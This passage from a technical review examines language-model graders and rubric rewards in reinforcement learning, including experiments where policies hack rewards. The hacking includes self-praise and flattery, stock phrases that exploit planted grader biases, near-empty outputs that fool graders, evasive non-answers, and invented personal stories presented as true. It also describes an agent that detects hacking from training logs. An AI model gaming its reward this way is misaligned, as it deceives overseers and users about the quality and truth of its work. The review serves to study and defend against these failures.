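Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, combined all these kinds of check. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on about 5,000 prompts, using a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, language models or both. They expressed exact requirements as short Python functions. One function, for example, returns 0 unless the text is a single article, and gives a point if the article contains the word "education".

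A language-model grader scores style using a "Plain Narrative" rubric, which describes simple, restrained prose. It gives a score from 1 to 5 on each of three criteria: voice and tone, ideas, and language. Each criterion has indicators, such as understated emotion, short sentences and specific sensory details. The grader is also told to treat any hint of artificiality as a significant failure. The system can combine scores in ways other than a weighted sum. Failing one critical criterion can cancel the rest of the reward, and extra credit can shrink once a criterion's score is high enough, which limits the gain from overdoing one feature.

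A grader can apply this style rubric using only the text, but nothing in the rubric requires the text to be true. When asked when it had felt most alive, the untrained model replied that it has no personal experiences. The trained model described the third day of a solo trek through the Swiss Alps. In a Chinese example about whether its parents had spoiled it, the trained model reasoned that it had no real experiences but could invent a realistic story, and then told one about a father in a textile factory without saying that it was fiction. A rubric that rewards lived detail and has no criterion for honesty gives such an answer more credit than a truthful refusal. The trained model's style was also not always plain, as when it described "a symphony of ache" in the Alps story.

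Across seven benchmarks for writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following, the average score rose from 65.3 to 70.5. The largest gain, 13 points, was on Judgemark, which tests how well a model grades writing rather than how well it writes. Without Judgemark, the average gain was 3.9 points. Several of the other tests use language-model judges, whose preferences may overlap with those of the training graders. Average reasoning scores barely changed, although accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 77.5% to 81.7% and the score on a programming test fell from 63.8 to 59.4.

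Huang and colleagues also found that training for style conflicted with training for exact constraints. Training only on creative and empathetic tasks lowered scores on two instruction-following tests by about six points each, and training only on instruction following lowered an emotional intelligence score by 2.2 points. They therefore trained in stages, with exact constraints first and open-ended writing later.

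Huang and colleagues soon saw reward hacking in their early runs, which covered only a few skills at a time. The policy learned to exploit particular criteria, and its reward jumped without any real improvement. They collected the responses with abnormally high rewards, looked for recurring patterns and wrote a new rubric to counter them. The rubric targets opening praise for the user's question and praise for the response itself, such as a closing note that calls it comprehensive.

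Huang and colleagues' filter against flattery and self-praise is a set of instructions to another language model, although they describe it as deterministic. The model first checks whether the response's opening sentence praises the question. "This is a great question" counts, but "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" does not, because it praises the field. The model then searches the whole text for favourable comments on the response itself. If it finds either kind of praise, the reward is zero, whatever the response's other merits. Huang and colleagues report fewer sudden jumps in reward and longer useful training, but they give no figures for runs with and without the filter.

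A filter like this blocks only the tricks that somebody has already noticed, and suppressing one habit can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, using a trained reward model rather than a prompted grader and subtracting a penalty for every token. They did four runs at each of three penalty strengths, including zero. As the penalty rose, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. They argue that this happens because expressions of doubt take up words and reward models already favour confident answers.

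Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can show whether such a correction removed a bias, shifted the pressure to another feature or lowered true quality. This holds even if the evaluators know the true quality of every response in the set, because the outcome depends on what the policy writes after training. They recommend using the corrected reward to train a policy or select responses, then measuring other features, including at least length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all the measurements needed.

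### Preferences for length and familiar wording

In Mikhailov and colleagues' comparisons, ten of the twelve models chose the longer response more often than people did. On average, the models chose it in 64.9% of pairs and people in 60.2%. Because people also favoured longer responses, only the difference counts as bias. For overall quality, this difference was 9.1 points when one response was at least twice as long as the other, and about zero when the lengths differed by less than a quarter. The difference also varied by criterion, from 1.4 points for relevance to 6.5 for naturalness.

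Longer answers also tend to score higher in rubric grading. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), an audit of medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rubric score 0.59 points higher on one dataset, with the question and the judge held fixed. On a dataset of medical conversations, the difference ranged from 0.68 to 1.23 points. Longer answers usually contain more information as well, so neither result isolates the effect of length. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also lists authoritative tone and fluent style among the features that studies have found judges to favour regardless of correctness.

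Models also tend to favour responses from their own family. Mikhailov and colleagues found a preference of 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points in nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model. This preference may matter less in GRPO than in a ranking of different models, because one policy writes all the responses to a prompt and an equal bonus for all of them cancels out. The preference can still affect training if some responses resemble the grader's own writing more than others do.

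Using several graders does not reliably solve the problem, because they share preferences. The five best graders in the study agreed with one another more than with people, most clearly on naturalness. A majority vote among them agreed with people slightly less than the best single grader did.

### Planting a preference in the grader

To see what a policy does with such a preference, Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, a training setup in which they plant the bias themselves. The policy is Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, trained with GRPO. A 27-billion-parameter model grades each response twice. In one call it applies the rubric and gives a clean score. In the other it checks for a single planted feature, and the reward is

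reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. A response with a clean score of 0.4 and the feature therefore earns as much as a response with a clean score of 0.9 without it.

Each run had one of four planted preferences: certain words, such as "empower" or a closing that begins "feel free"; a tone of blessing or reassurance; self-praise; or a fixed structure, such as a three-part layout. Each preference was used with two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical conversations, for a total of eight runs.

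A "clean" score contains no planted bonus, but the model that gives it may still have natural biases. As a check, two of the researchers regraded responses from 24 training steps. Their scores differed from the clean ones by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Six of the eight runs showed hacking, meaning that the reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. Wang and colleagues date the onset to the first step at which the average bonus per response and the share of top-scoring responses containing the feature are both past their thresholds. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result. The table gives this step, with the earliest and latest results in brackets, and the trained policy's score on a benchmark for the same kind of task. The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with success early in training.

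| Dataset | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Onset of hacking | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 36.1 |

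The first three rows show scores on IFBench, which tests instructions that code can check. The policy scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without a planted preference. The corresponding HealthBench scores were 42.8 and 47.4. All six hacked policies did worse than the clean run, and four did worse than the untrained model. Self-praise was the last preference the policy learned on each dataset, and it lowered scores the most.

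Benchmarks judged by a language model can fail to show this damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to general requests, the self-praising policy trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5 and the clean one 8.5, even though the self-praising policy scored almost ten points lower on IFBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewards some of the same traits the policy had learned to produce.

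### Which preferences a policy finds and exploits

Wang and colleagues explain the different onsets by how often a feature accompanies good work. They counted a response as successful if its clean score exceeded 0.5, and computed an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, before any hacking:

OR = [p_s / (1 − p_s)] / [p_u / (1 − p_u)]

Here p_s is the share of successful responses that contain the feature, and p_u is the share of unsuccessful ones that do. An odds ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both. If 10% of unsuccessful responses contained self-praise, an odds ratio of 0.53 would mean about 5.6% of successful ones did.

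If a feature often appears in successful responses, training reinforces it along with the work that earned the clean score. The policy then writes the feature and receives the bonus more often. If the feature appears mostly in poor responses, the low clean score offsets part of the bonus, and the feature spreads more slowly. Within each dataset, the onsets follow this order exactly.

However, little evidence supports this account. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and report that the relationship held. But at both bonuses, the format preference on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the word preference on HealthBench, yet hacking began more than 180 steps later on VerInstruct. A difference between the datasets could explain this. If so, only the ordering within each dataset supports the account, and that ordering comes from three runs.

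An odds ratio also does not account for how common a feature is. Hacking did not occur in two runs, one targeting tone on VerInstruct and the other format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy so rarely wrote a blessing in an instruction-following task, or used a rigid layout in a medical answer, that it had little chance to discover the bonus. They expect longer training might have changed this but did not test it.

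Once a policy finds a preference, how fast it exploits it seems to depend on how easily it can produce the preferred feature. In five of the six runs, the share of responses with the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the onset. The exception was format on VerInstruct. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained policy to write each feature, it succeeded in 100% of attempts for certain words, 98.7% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for format. The format feature took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% of responses, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. The word preference on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps. Since format was the only slow case, other differences between the features could also explain its slower spread.

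A larger bonus did make hacking start earlier. On HealthBench, hacking of the word preference began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. All of these are large rewards for a stock phrase. The experiments show what a preference does once it exists, but not how strong graders' natural preferences are. The audits don't establish this either. Mikhailov and colleagues report how often judges choose the longer response, not how many points its length earns. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* reports score differences, but these may partly reflect the extra content of longer answers. Huang and colleagues' system provides better evidence that a natural preference can be strong enough to matter, because its self-praise appeared without a planted bonus.

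### Detecting hacking from training logs

In an ordinary training run, nobody can see the clean score separately, so Wang and colleagues built an agent that works from the logged prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores. The agent is a language model with tools for reading and analysing files. It compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about what the policy is exploiting, measures how often the suspected feature appears, and narrows down the training step at which the feature began to appear much more often.

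The better of two versions found hacking in all six runs, and the steps it named were off by 20 on average. Most of the error came from the format run, where it named step 383 instead of the reference step, 301, though 383 lies within the reference range. A general-purpose coding agent using the same language model was off by 33 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which read a few responses at each of 16 fixed steps, missed the hacking in all three HealthBench runs, and giving one of these monitors the scores did not help.

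The agent identified the cause less reliably than the date. In the run that rewarded a "feel free" closing, the other version noticed the phrase but labelled the problem self-praise. It also labelled the tone preference as growing length. In a trial with a different language model, the agent compared little more than the first and last steps of the VerInstruct word run. It correctly identified the final responses as hacked but dated the onset to step 631 instead of 116.

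All six logs contained hacking, so the test also couldn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms, which a developer would most need to know before relying on it. The agent could read each log to the end before choosing a date, whereas a monitor meant to stop a run in time would have only the steps so far.

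## Why graders are kept from seeing the image or the reference answer

A grader can also credit a response for something it lacks, because the grader has supplied the missing part itself. This error is called self-answering. Suppose a photograph shows a station clock, the user asks for the time, and a criterion requires the response to state it correctly. The policy describes the clock's hands but never gives a time. A grader with access to the photograph can read the clock, arrive at 18:15 and mark the criterion as met. Some developers try to prevent this by withholding an input, such as the image or the reference answer, from the grader.

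The argument for withholding, which Yu and colleagues apply to image tasks, rests on three premises:

1. A grader that can solve the task tends to grade its own solution in place of the response.
2. The image or the reference answer makes this easier, because the grader can infer or copy the answer.
3. Training reinforces the undeserved credit, so a rare error can turn into a common behaviour.

### Graders that answer the question themselves

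Much of the evidence on the first premise comes from tasks without images. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) investigated the training run in which nearly every output of the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, turned into "Thought Process:". The grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the reference answer and the response. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the grader still accepted about 90% of them.

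Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of graders ten near-empty responses to five sets of questions. The responses were a blank space, three punctuation marks and six stock openings, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." None contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-4o accepted the blank space for 35.9% of the problems and a colon for 24.4%. Its worst result was 53.6%, for one of the stock openings. Averaged over all ten responses and five sets, the false-positive rate was 14.6% for GPT-4o, 6.0% for OpenAI's o1, 12.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 80.6% for Llama 3 70B.

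Larger graders were not reliably safer. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest near-empty responses, but its verdicts on ordinary responses agreed with people's only slightly more often than chance. The false-positive rate rose at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, was low at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that the largest models solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. They had sometimes seen Claude 4 do this, but rarely other models.

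Their results allow a rough test of whether graders credit empty responses with their own solutions. If they do, they should accept fewer empty responses on problems that they can't solve. GSM8K is easy, MATH (high-school competition problems) is harder, and AIME (a mathematics olympiad qualifier) is harder still. The table shows average false-positive rates for four graders, both when they gave an immediate verdict and when they reasoned first and the majority of five verdicts counted.

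| Grader | GSM8K, immediate | MATH, immediate | AIME, immediate | GSM8K, reasoned | MATH, reasoned | AIME, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 95.5% | 81.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 87.6% | 51.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 96.7% | 82.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.1% | 85.6% | 82.0% | 77.9% | 42.5% | 7.9% |

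When the graders reasoned first, all four accepted fewer empty responses as the problems got harder, and the two small graders accepted few on AIME. The answers in GSM8K and AIME are both plain numbers, so the form of the reference answer probably doesn't explain the difference. Self-answering would produce this pattern, because a grader that solves the problem and gets the reference answer returns a yes even though the response is empty. This explanation fits the immediate verdicts less well, since the Llama graders accepted empty responses about as often on AIME as on GSM8K. Something else probably caused many of those errors. Zhao and colleagues conclude only that reasoning helps some graders on some tasks and harms others.

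The researchers tested the self-answering hypothesis by removing the question from the grader's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer. For Qwen2.5-72B with immediate verdicts, the average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, from 54.0% to zero on AIME and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Because the grader had no question to answer, self-answering can hardly explain the remaining false positives.

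Telling a grader not to solve the problem may not be enough. The standard prompt for General-Verifier, a model trained to compare answers, contains this instruction, yet the model accepted a blank space as a correct answer to 66.8% of MATH problems.

Near-empty responses are the easier part of the problem to fix. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 solutions, cut off after their first sentence and labelled as wrong, to 160,000 graded examples and trained two graders on the combined set. The average false-positive rate was 0.1% for the 7-billion-parameter grader and 0.8% for the 32-billion-parameter one. Most of the improvement came from the original examples. An earlier grader, trained on them alone from the same 7-billion-parameter model, had a rate of 1.1%, down from 12.6% before that training. On ordinary responses, the smaller new grader agreed with people about as well as the earlier one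 did.

Some later graders also resist these responses without this remedy. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested seven graders with 14 kinds of empty or irrelevant answer, and the newest general-purpose model, Qwen3.6-35B, accepted essentially one of them. But ordinary wrong solutions can also mislead a grader. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that policies used them to easily exploit graders with no special training on school arithmetic.

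Graders can also fill a gap in the middle of a response. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a derivation that uses two facts to conclude that something is controlled, but doesn't cite the rule that connects them. A formal checker rejected the step, while the language-model graders accepted it, apparently because they supplied the missing rule. This is a single illustrative case, but it shows the same error on a task where the text contains everything the grader needs.

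### When solving the task first helps

A grader that works out its own answer can also be more accurate. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a four-billion-parameter model answered GSM8K problems in a format that discouraged reasoning, graded its own answers without a reference answer, and trained on those grades. The share of answers it accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%.

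Zhou compared two ways of having the grader solve the problem itself, both with the response in view. When told to solve the problem and then compare, the grader still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. The response's answer apparently influenced its supposedly independent solution. When the grader had to commit to its own final answer before using the response, it accepted 1.2%. It could then accept a wrong answer only if it had made the same mistake, so its false-positive rate could not exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. When the second method was used as the training reward, the false-positive rate stayed at zero.

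In the error that Zhou describes, the response's answer influences the grader's solution. Self-answering is the reverse error, in which the grader's solution influences how it reads the response. Recording the two answers separately and comparing them strictly prevents both errors, since an empty response has no answer to compare. The first premise therefore needs a qualification: solving the task does harm when the grader fails to keep its own answer separate from the response's.

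*Do Before You Judge* (2025) finds that graders that answer a question first and use their answer as a guide come to depend mainly on their own knowledge. It recommends the method for graders that answer accurately in the subject. To answer a question about a photograph, the grader would need to see it, so this method is an alternative to withholding the image.

### How Yu and colleagues withhold inputs

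Yu and colleagues separate reading the response from judging it wherever they can. About 61% of the criteria in their grader's training data are verifiable, meaning that code can check them against a correct value, such as an option letter, number, time, list, piece of text or the position of an object in the image. The other criteria need a judgement about meaning.

For a verifiable criterion, the grader only extracts the value given in the response. It receives the text of the question, the response, the wording of the criterion and the type of check, but not the image or the correct value. Ordinary code then compares the extracted value with the correct one. In the clock example, the criterion would refer to the time without giving it, and the system would store 18:15 separately. Because the response doesn't include a time, the grader should return an empty value, which the code scores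 as zero.

The extractor must return a value and never judge whether the response meets a criterion. If it could return "true" for a criterion such as "the response gives the right time", the exact check would only confirm the extractor's own judgement.

For the other criteria, the same grader receives the question, the response, the criterion and a text reference, and returns a score. It needs the reference to decide whether a differently worded answer means the same thing. Yu and colleagues therefore withhold the reference answer only during extraction, though they withhold the image in both cases.

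One example shows what the exact check adds. The question is which component in a power plant diagram uses coal and water to make steam, and the answer is the boiler. The response refers to "the main heat exchange vessel" and adds that the exact label depends on the terminology. The extractor found no named component, so the response scored zero. A grader that compared the response with the reference answer gave full credit, while noting that the response never used the word "boiler". Some people might give partial credit, since the description fits a boiler, but the question was about the component in the diagram, and the response did not name it.

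Withholding inputs doesn't make an untrained grader reliable. Yu and colleagues' grader handled 71.7% of criteria correctly before training and 95.0% after reinforcement learning on about 18,000 examples. Before training, its errors came mostly from choosing the wrong kind of check or misjudging meaning. The correct labels came from votes among several stronger models, so these figures measure agreement with those models.

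### What the image and the reference answer changed

To test the second premise, Yu and colleagues audited the grader on 1,000 regular responses and 1,000 abnormal ones. A language model wrote most of the abnormal responses by altering regular ones. They fall into four groups of 250:

- responses with analysis but no final answer
- fluent responses on an irrelevant subject
- plausible responses with at least one wrong answer
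- adversarial responses that imitate tricks found in an earlier search for the grader's weaknesses, such as replacing the answer with invented technical terms.

A language model also labelled which criteria each altered response met. Two others checked the labels and removed inconsistent cases.

The audit compared the default system with three variants. One showed the grader the image, one removed all restrictions on what it saw, and one dropped the exact check. The last four columns give false-positive rates.

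| Setting | Accuracy on regular responses | No final answer | Irrelevant | Plausible but wrong | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| With the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Everything shown | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No exact check | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

When the grader saw the image, false-positive rates rose in every group, most of all for responses without a final answer. This fits self-answering, because a grader can most easily substitute its own answer when the response gives none. Accuracy on regular responses hardly changed, so an audit of typical responses would have missed the difference.

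Wrong answers are a cleaner test. If a response states a wrong value and the extractor returns the correct one, the extractor must have taken it from somewhere other than the stated answer. On verifiable criteria, the false-positive rate for plausible but wrong responses was 3.2% by default, 4.7% with the image and 5.7% with everything shown. In some of these cases, the correct value may still have come from the response itself, since a response can mention the right value in its reasoning and then give another as its answer.

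The differences are small for groups of 250 responses. Yu and colleagues graded the same responses in every setting, so the uncertainty in each gap depends on the verdicts that changed. Assuming each response counted once, the 2.6-point gap on missing answers between the default system and the version with the image is a net change of six or seven responses. If every change added undeserved credit, the 95% interval for the gap would be 0.6 to 4.6 points. If about twelve responses gained credit and six lost it, the interval would be −0.8 to 6.0 and would include zero. If the two versions had graded different responses, the interval would be wider still, about −3.3 to +8.5.

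When graders are shown everything, the gap is 4.2 points. The same calculation gives a range of 1.7 to 6.7 points if every change goes one way, and 0.5 to 7.9 if six go the other way. The evidence that showing everything increases false positives is therefore stronger than the evidence that showing only the image does.

These intervals are rough. The rates seem to be calculated per criterion, with about three criteria per response, so the true intervals may be narrower, though not by much if verdicts on the same response tend to be wrong together. Yu and colleagues don't report how many criteria are behind each rate, how many verdicts changed, or whether they retrained the grader for each setting. If they used a grader trained only on the default inputs, the unfamiliar inputs could have caused some of the extra errors. Language models also wrote and labelled the responses, and a few wrong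 labels could affect a comparison this close.

Withholding the image or the reference answer removes only a minority of the errors, even if the measured differences are exact. On responses with no final answer, hiding the image lowered the false positive rate from 14.1% to 11.5%, or by about a fifth. The default grader made the remaining errors without seeing the image or, during extraction, the correct value. Part of the reason is that a response with no final answer can still mention the correct value several times in its analysis, and an extractor can mistake a passing mention for a conclusion.

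### Whether training reinforces the credit

The collapsed run that Zhao and colleagues investigated shows that training can reinforce empty answers when they receive credit. In another study, described by Gupta and Joshi, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly onto empty outputs.

But a grader's weakness doesn't always lead to exploitation. Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO in 36 main runs against seven graders. Training can reinforce a faulty kind of response only if the policy sometimes writes it and the grader accepts it, so they multiplied how often the policy wrote each kind by how often the grader accepted it. With 256 responses per training step, a string that makes up 2% of responses and is accepted 60% of the time receives about three undeserved rewards each step.

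Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 responses contained such a string, so Lyu and colleagues added these strings to the examples used in an earlier round of fine-tuning. After that, policies exploited the grader in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 runs on easy ones. In every run where the policy exploited the grader, the first string it exploited was the one with the highest product. In three control runs without added strings, the policy did not exploit the grader within 300 steps.

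A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. One grader judged the policy's own answers with 97.9% accuracy, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. But policies exploited that grader in all three of its runs on hard problems, and exploited the original model in one of three. The audit by Yu and colleagues suggests the same, since false positives increased while accuracy on regular responses stayed the same.

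Hard problems matter because GRPO scores each response relative to the others for the same question. If a grader answered every question itself and credited every response, all the rewards would be equal and every advantage would be zero. A grader does harm when it supplies the answer only for responses that don't give a definite one. Suppose seven responses to the clock question name wrong times and an eighth names none. If the grader rejects the seven and credits the eighth, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65 and the policy learns to avoid naming a time.

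The audit suggests that the policy has this incentive to avoid a final answer whether or not the grader sees the image. The default grader, which doesn't see it, gave undeserved credit on 11.5% of criteria when a response had no final answer and on 5.6% when the final answer was wrong. When the grader saw the image, the rates were 14.1% and 6.6%. A correct answer still earns far more reward than an evasive one, so the incentive matters mainly on questions the policy can't yet answer.

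In Lyu and colleagues' training runs, the step at which exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to the number of undeserved rewards per step at the start. If the same were true for image tasks, withholding the image, which reduces the false-positive rate from 14.1% to 11.5%, would delay exploitation by a little under a quarter and prevent it only in borderline cases. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from short strings in mathematics to a different kind of error.

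Yu and colleagues didn't directly test the effect of hiding the image from the grader, because none of their training runs used a grader that could see it. Their full system outscored exact answer checks by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training set. Across the 45 comparisons (15 benchmarks for each of three training sets), it scored higher in 31, lower in 12 and the same in two. The largest gain was 7.0 points on We-Math and the largest loss was 3.6 points on DynaMath, both of which test visual mathematics. But exact answer checks don't use the image either, so these results can't show whether hiding it from a grader improves the policy. Testing that would take two runs with the same policy, prompts and rubrics, with the grader shown the image in only one, and an independent check of the resulting responses.

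### Cost and accuracy

Yang and colleagues withhold the image because, they report, language models judged answers more accurately than vision-language models did and invented fewer details, though they give no figures for the comparison. A grader that only compares two pieces of text can't misread the image. A grader given the image also may not use it, as the title of *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) suggests.

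Text also takes less computation to process. Yang and colleagues count 2,678 tokens for a photograph of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels in Qwen2.5-VL. Including that photograph when grading each of 16 responses would add almost 43,000 tokens, unless the grader could process the image once and reuse the result. The question, the reference answer and a short predicted answer usually take up far fewer tokens.

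Yang and colleagues checked 1,000 cases and found no wrong verdicts, which only partly supports the claim of accuracy. If the cases were a random sample, zero errors would imply an error rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But they don't say how they chose the cases or whether any answers were empty or evasive.

Training with this text-only grader improved the policy. In the version that always used full-resolution images, the score rose from 68.2 to 71.2 on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, and from 61.6 to 67.5 on MMVet, a test of mixed visual skills. It stayed at 68.6 on RealWorldQA, which uses everyday scenes. Yang and colleagues didn't train the same policy with an image-reading grader, so these results don't show whether a text-only grader works better than one that sees the image.

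### What each kind of withholding prevents

Developers withhold several other inputs from graders, for different reasons and at different costs.

| Input withheld | Error it is meant to prevent | What the grader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Answering from the picture, or misreading it | Evidence for claims that the rubric and reference answer don't cover |
| Reference answer | Copying the correct value and attributing it to the response | The means to judge correctness, unless an exact check follows |
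| Question | Solving the problem | The context for judging whether two answers are equivalent |
| Author's identity | Favouring a particular model | Little of relevance to the response's quality |
| Policy's reasoning | Accepting a wrong answer because the argument sounds convincing | Evidence that a correct answer came from faulty steps |

In Yu and colleagues' system, the extractor doesn't see the reference answer, but the code that scores the response still compares the extracted value with it. A grader that works without any reference answer must instead rely on its own knowledge. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that, in a single run on mathematics, such a grader was a weaker source of reward than the answer key on problems that the policy mostly failed. The grader gave responses an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, while only 17% were. Gupta and Joshi cite a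 grader of this kind that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

Withholding the question works well for arithmetic, where the grader only has to check whether two numbers match. Zhao and colleagues advise caution for other tasks, because whether two answers are equivalent often depends on the question. If a user asks where a cup is and the reference answer is "left", the response "beside the plate" might be right or wrong, and without the question a grader can't even determine that the answer concerns a location.

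A grader may also fail to detect that an input it needs is missing. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) tested graders on records of AI agents' actions that were missing some of the agents' calls to outside tools. For 30 records that ended at an error, one grader consistently flagged an error in two. After the researchers restored the missing calls, it did so in 20. It had often declined to judge the incomplete records, but the graders' responses didn't identify which calls were missing. A developer who withholds an input therefore has to work out which criteria depend on it instead of relying on the grader to point them out.

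Evaluations often hide which model wrote a response. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025), for example, gave each model an anonymous label. This matters less in GRPO, where one policy writes all the responses in a group. Yang and colleagues hide the policy's reasoning and pass on only the predicted answer, which gives the policy less text with which to persuade the grader. Seeing the reasoning doesn't always help the grader check a response. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), graders that saw an agent's steps were no better at catching an invented sentence in its final reply than graders that didn't.

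## Text that stands in for an image or a recording

A grader without access to the image can still reward accurate perception if the training system gives it text describing the relevant contents of the image. Some developers give the grader a list of written facts about the image to compare with the response. Others have the policy write a caption, then have a model that reads only the caption answer questions about the image.

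### Checking a response against written facts

Rewarding correct answers alone does little to improve how a policy reads an image. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-R1*, had people check the work of one policy, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 50 geometry problems before and after such training. Its correct answers rose from 30 to 38, but its correctly read diagrams rose only from 22 to 24. After training, it misread the diagram in 15 of the 38 problems it answered correctly, and an exact answer check gives those answers the same reward as the rest.

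Xiao and colleagues needed a written record of what each diagram shows so that they could reward a model for reading it correctly. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a stronger model that could process the diagrams, wrote worked solutions to 2,101 geometry problems, and the researchers kept those that reached the right answer. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-32B, then extracted the facts about the diagram that each solution used, for example that a line GE has length 10 or that two lines are perpendicular. This left 1,442 problems with written facts. Because the facts come from solutions, they cover what matters to the problem and leave out details such as the colour of a line.

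During training, Qwen2.5-32B also acts as the grader. It receives the response and the facts, and judges for each fact whether the response reflects it. The perception reward is the share that it does:

r_v = facts reflected in the response / facts in the list

The full reward adds this to three other terms:

r = α·r_f + β·r_a + γ·r_v + r_p

Here r_f rewards the required format, r_a rewards a correct final answer, and r_p penalizes repeated phrases. Xiao and colleagues added the penalty because the perception reward made responses more repetitive. They set γ to 0.7, so a response that reflects three of four facts gets a perception reward of 0.525, whether or not its answer is right.

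The table shows the policy's average score over eight benchmarks, four of visual mathematics and four of general image understanding.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 47.4 |
| Answer and format rewards | 50.6 |
| The same, with the repetition penalty | 51.7 |
| The same, with the written facts but no penalty | 51.6 |
| Full reward | 53.0 |
| Image-reading grader instead of written facts | 51.0 |

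Training with the full reward scores 2.4 points higher than ordinary training, but part of that gain comes from the repetition penalty. Adding the written facts when the penalty is already present raises the score by 1.4 points, which is the fairest measure of their effect. The people who checked the 50 problems found better evidence that the policy had learned to read diagrams. The trained policy correctly read ten diagrams that the untrained policy had misread, and misread two that the untrained policy had read correctly. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

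The weight γ hardly mattered. Any value from 0.1 to 0.9 gave an average between 52.5 and 53.0. This is largely because, in GRPO, a reward's weight doesn't affect the advantages when the responses differ only in that reward.

The strength of the grader mattered much more, and written facts did not make up for a weak one. When a 7-billion-parameter model compared the responses with the facts, the perception reward rose quickly and levelled off early, and the trained policy scored lower than the untrained one on two of the mathematics benchmarks.

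The image-reading grader in the last row, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, rated how well each response matched the image on a scale from 0 to 1. Its ratings levelled off after about 100 steps, and from then on the policy answered fewer training problems correctly than it did when graded on written facts. Xiao and colleagues call this reward hacking. But their two graders differ in scoring method as well as in access to the image, since the image-reading grader gives one overall rating and the text-only grader judges each fact separately.

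### Answering questions from a caption

Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, treat a caption as good if a reader who can't see the image can use it to answer questions about the image. The policy, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, receives an image and writes several captions. A small text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, then reads one caption and a multiple-choice question and picks an option, which a program compares with the correct one. The program repeats this N times for each caption, drawing a question at random from those written for the image and shuffling the options each time. The reward is the average accuracy:

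R = (1/N) · Σ_k [1 if the answer to question k is correct, otherwise 0]

The text-only model uses the caption to answer questions, and the caption is graded by checking those answers against an answer key rather than by a model's opinion. The model must not see the image, because it could then answer without the caption.

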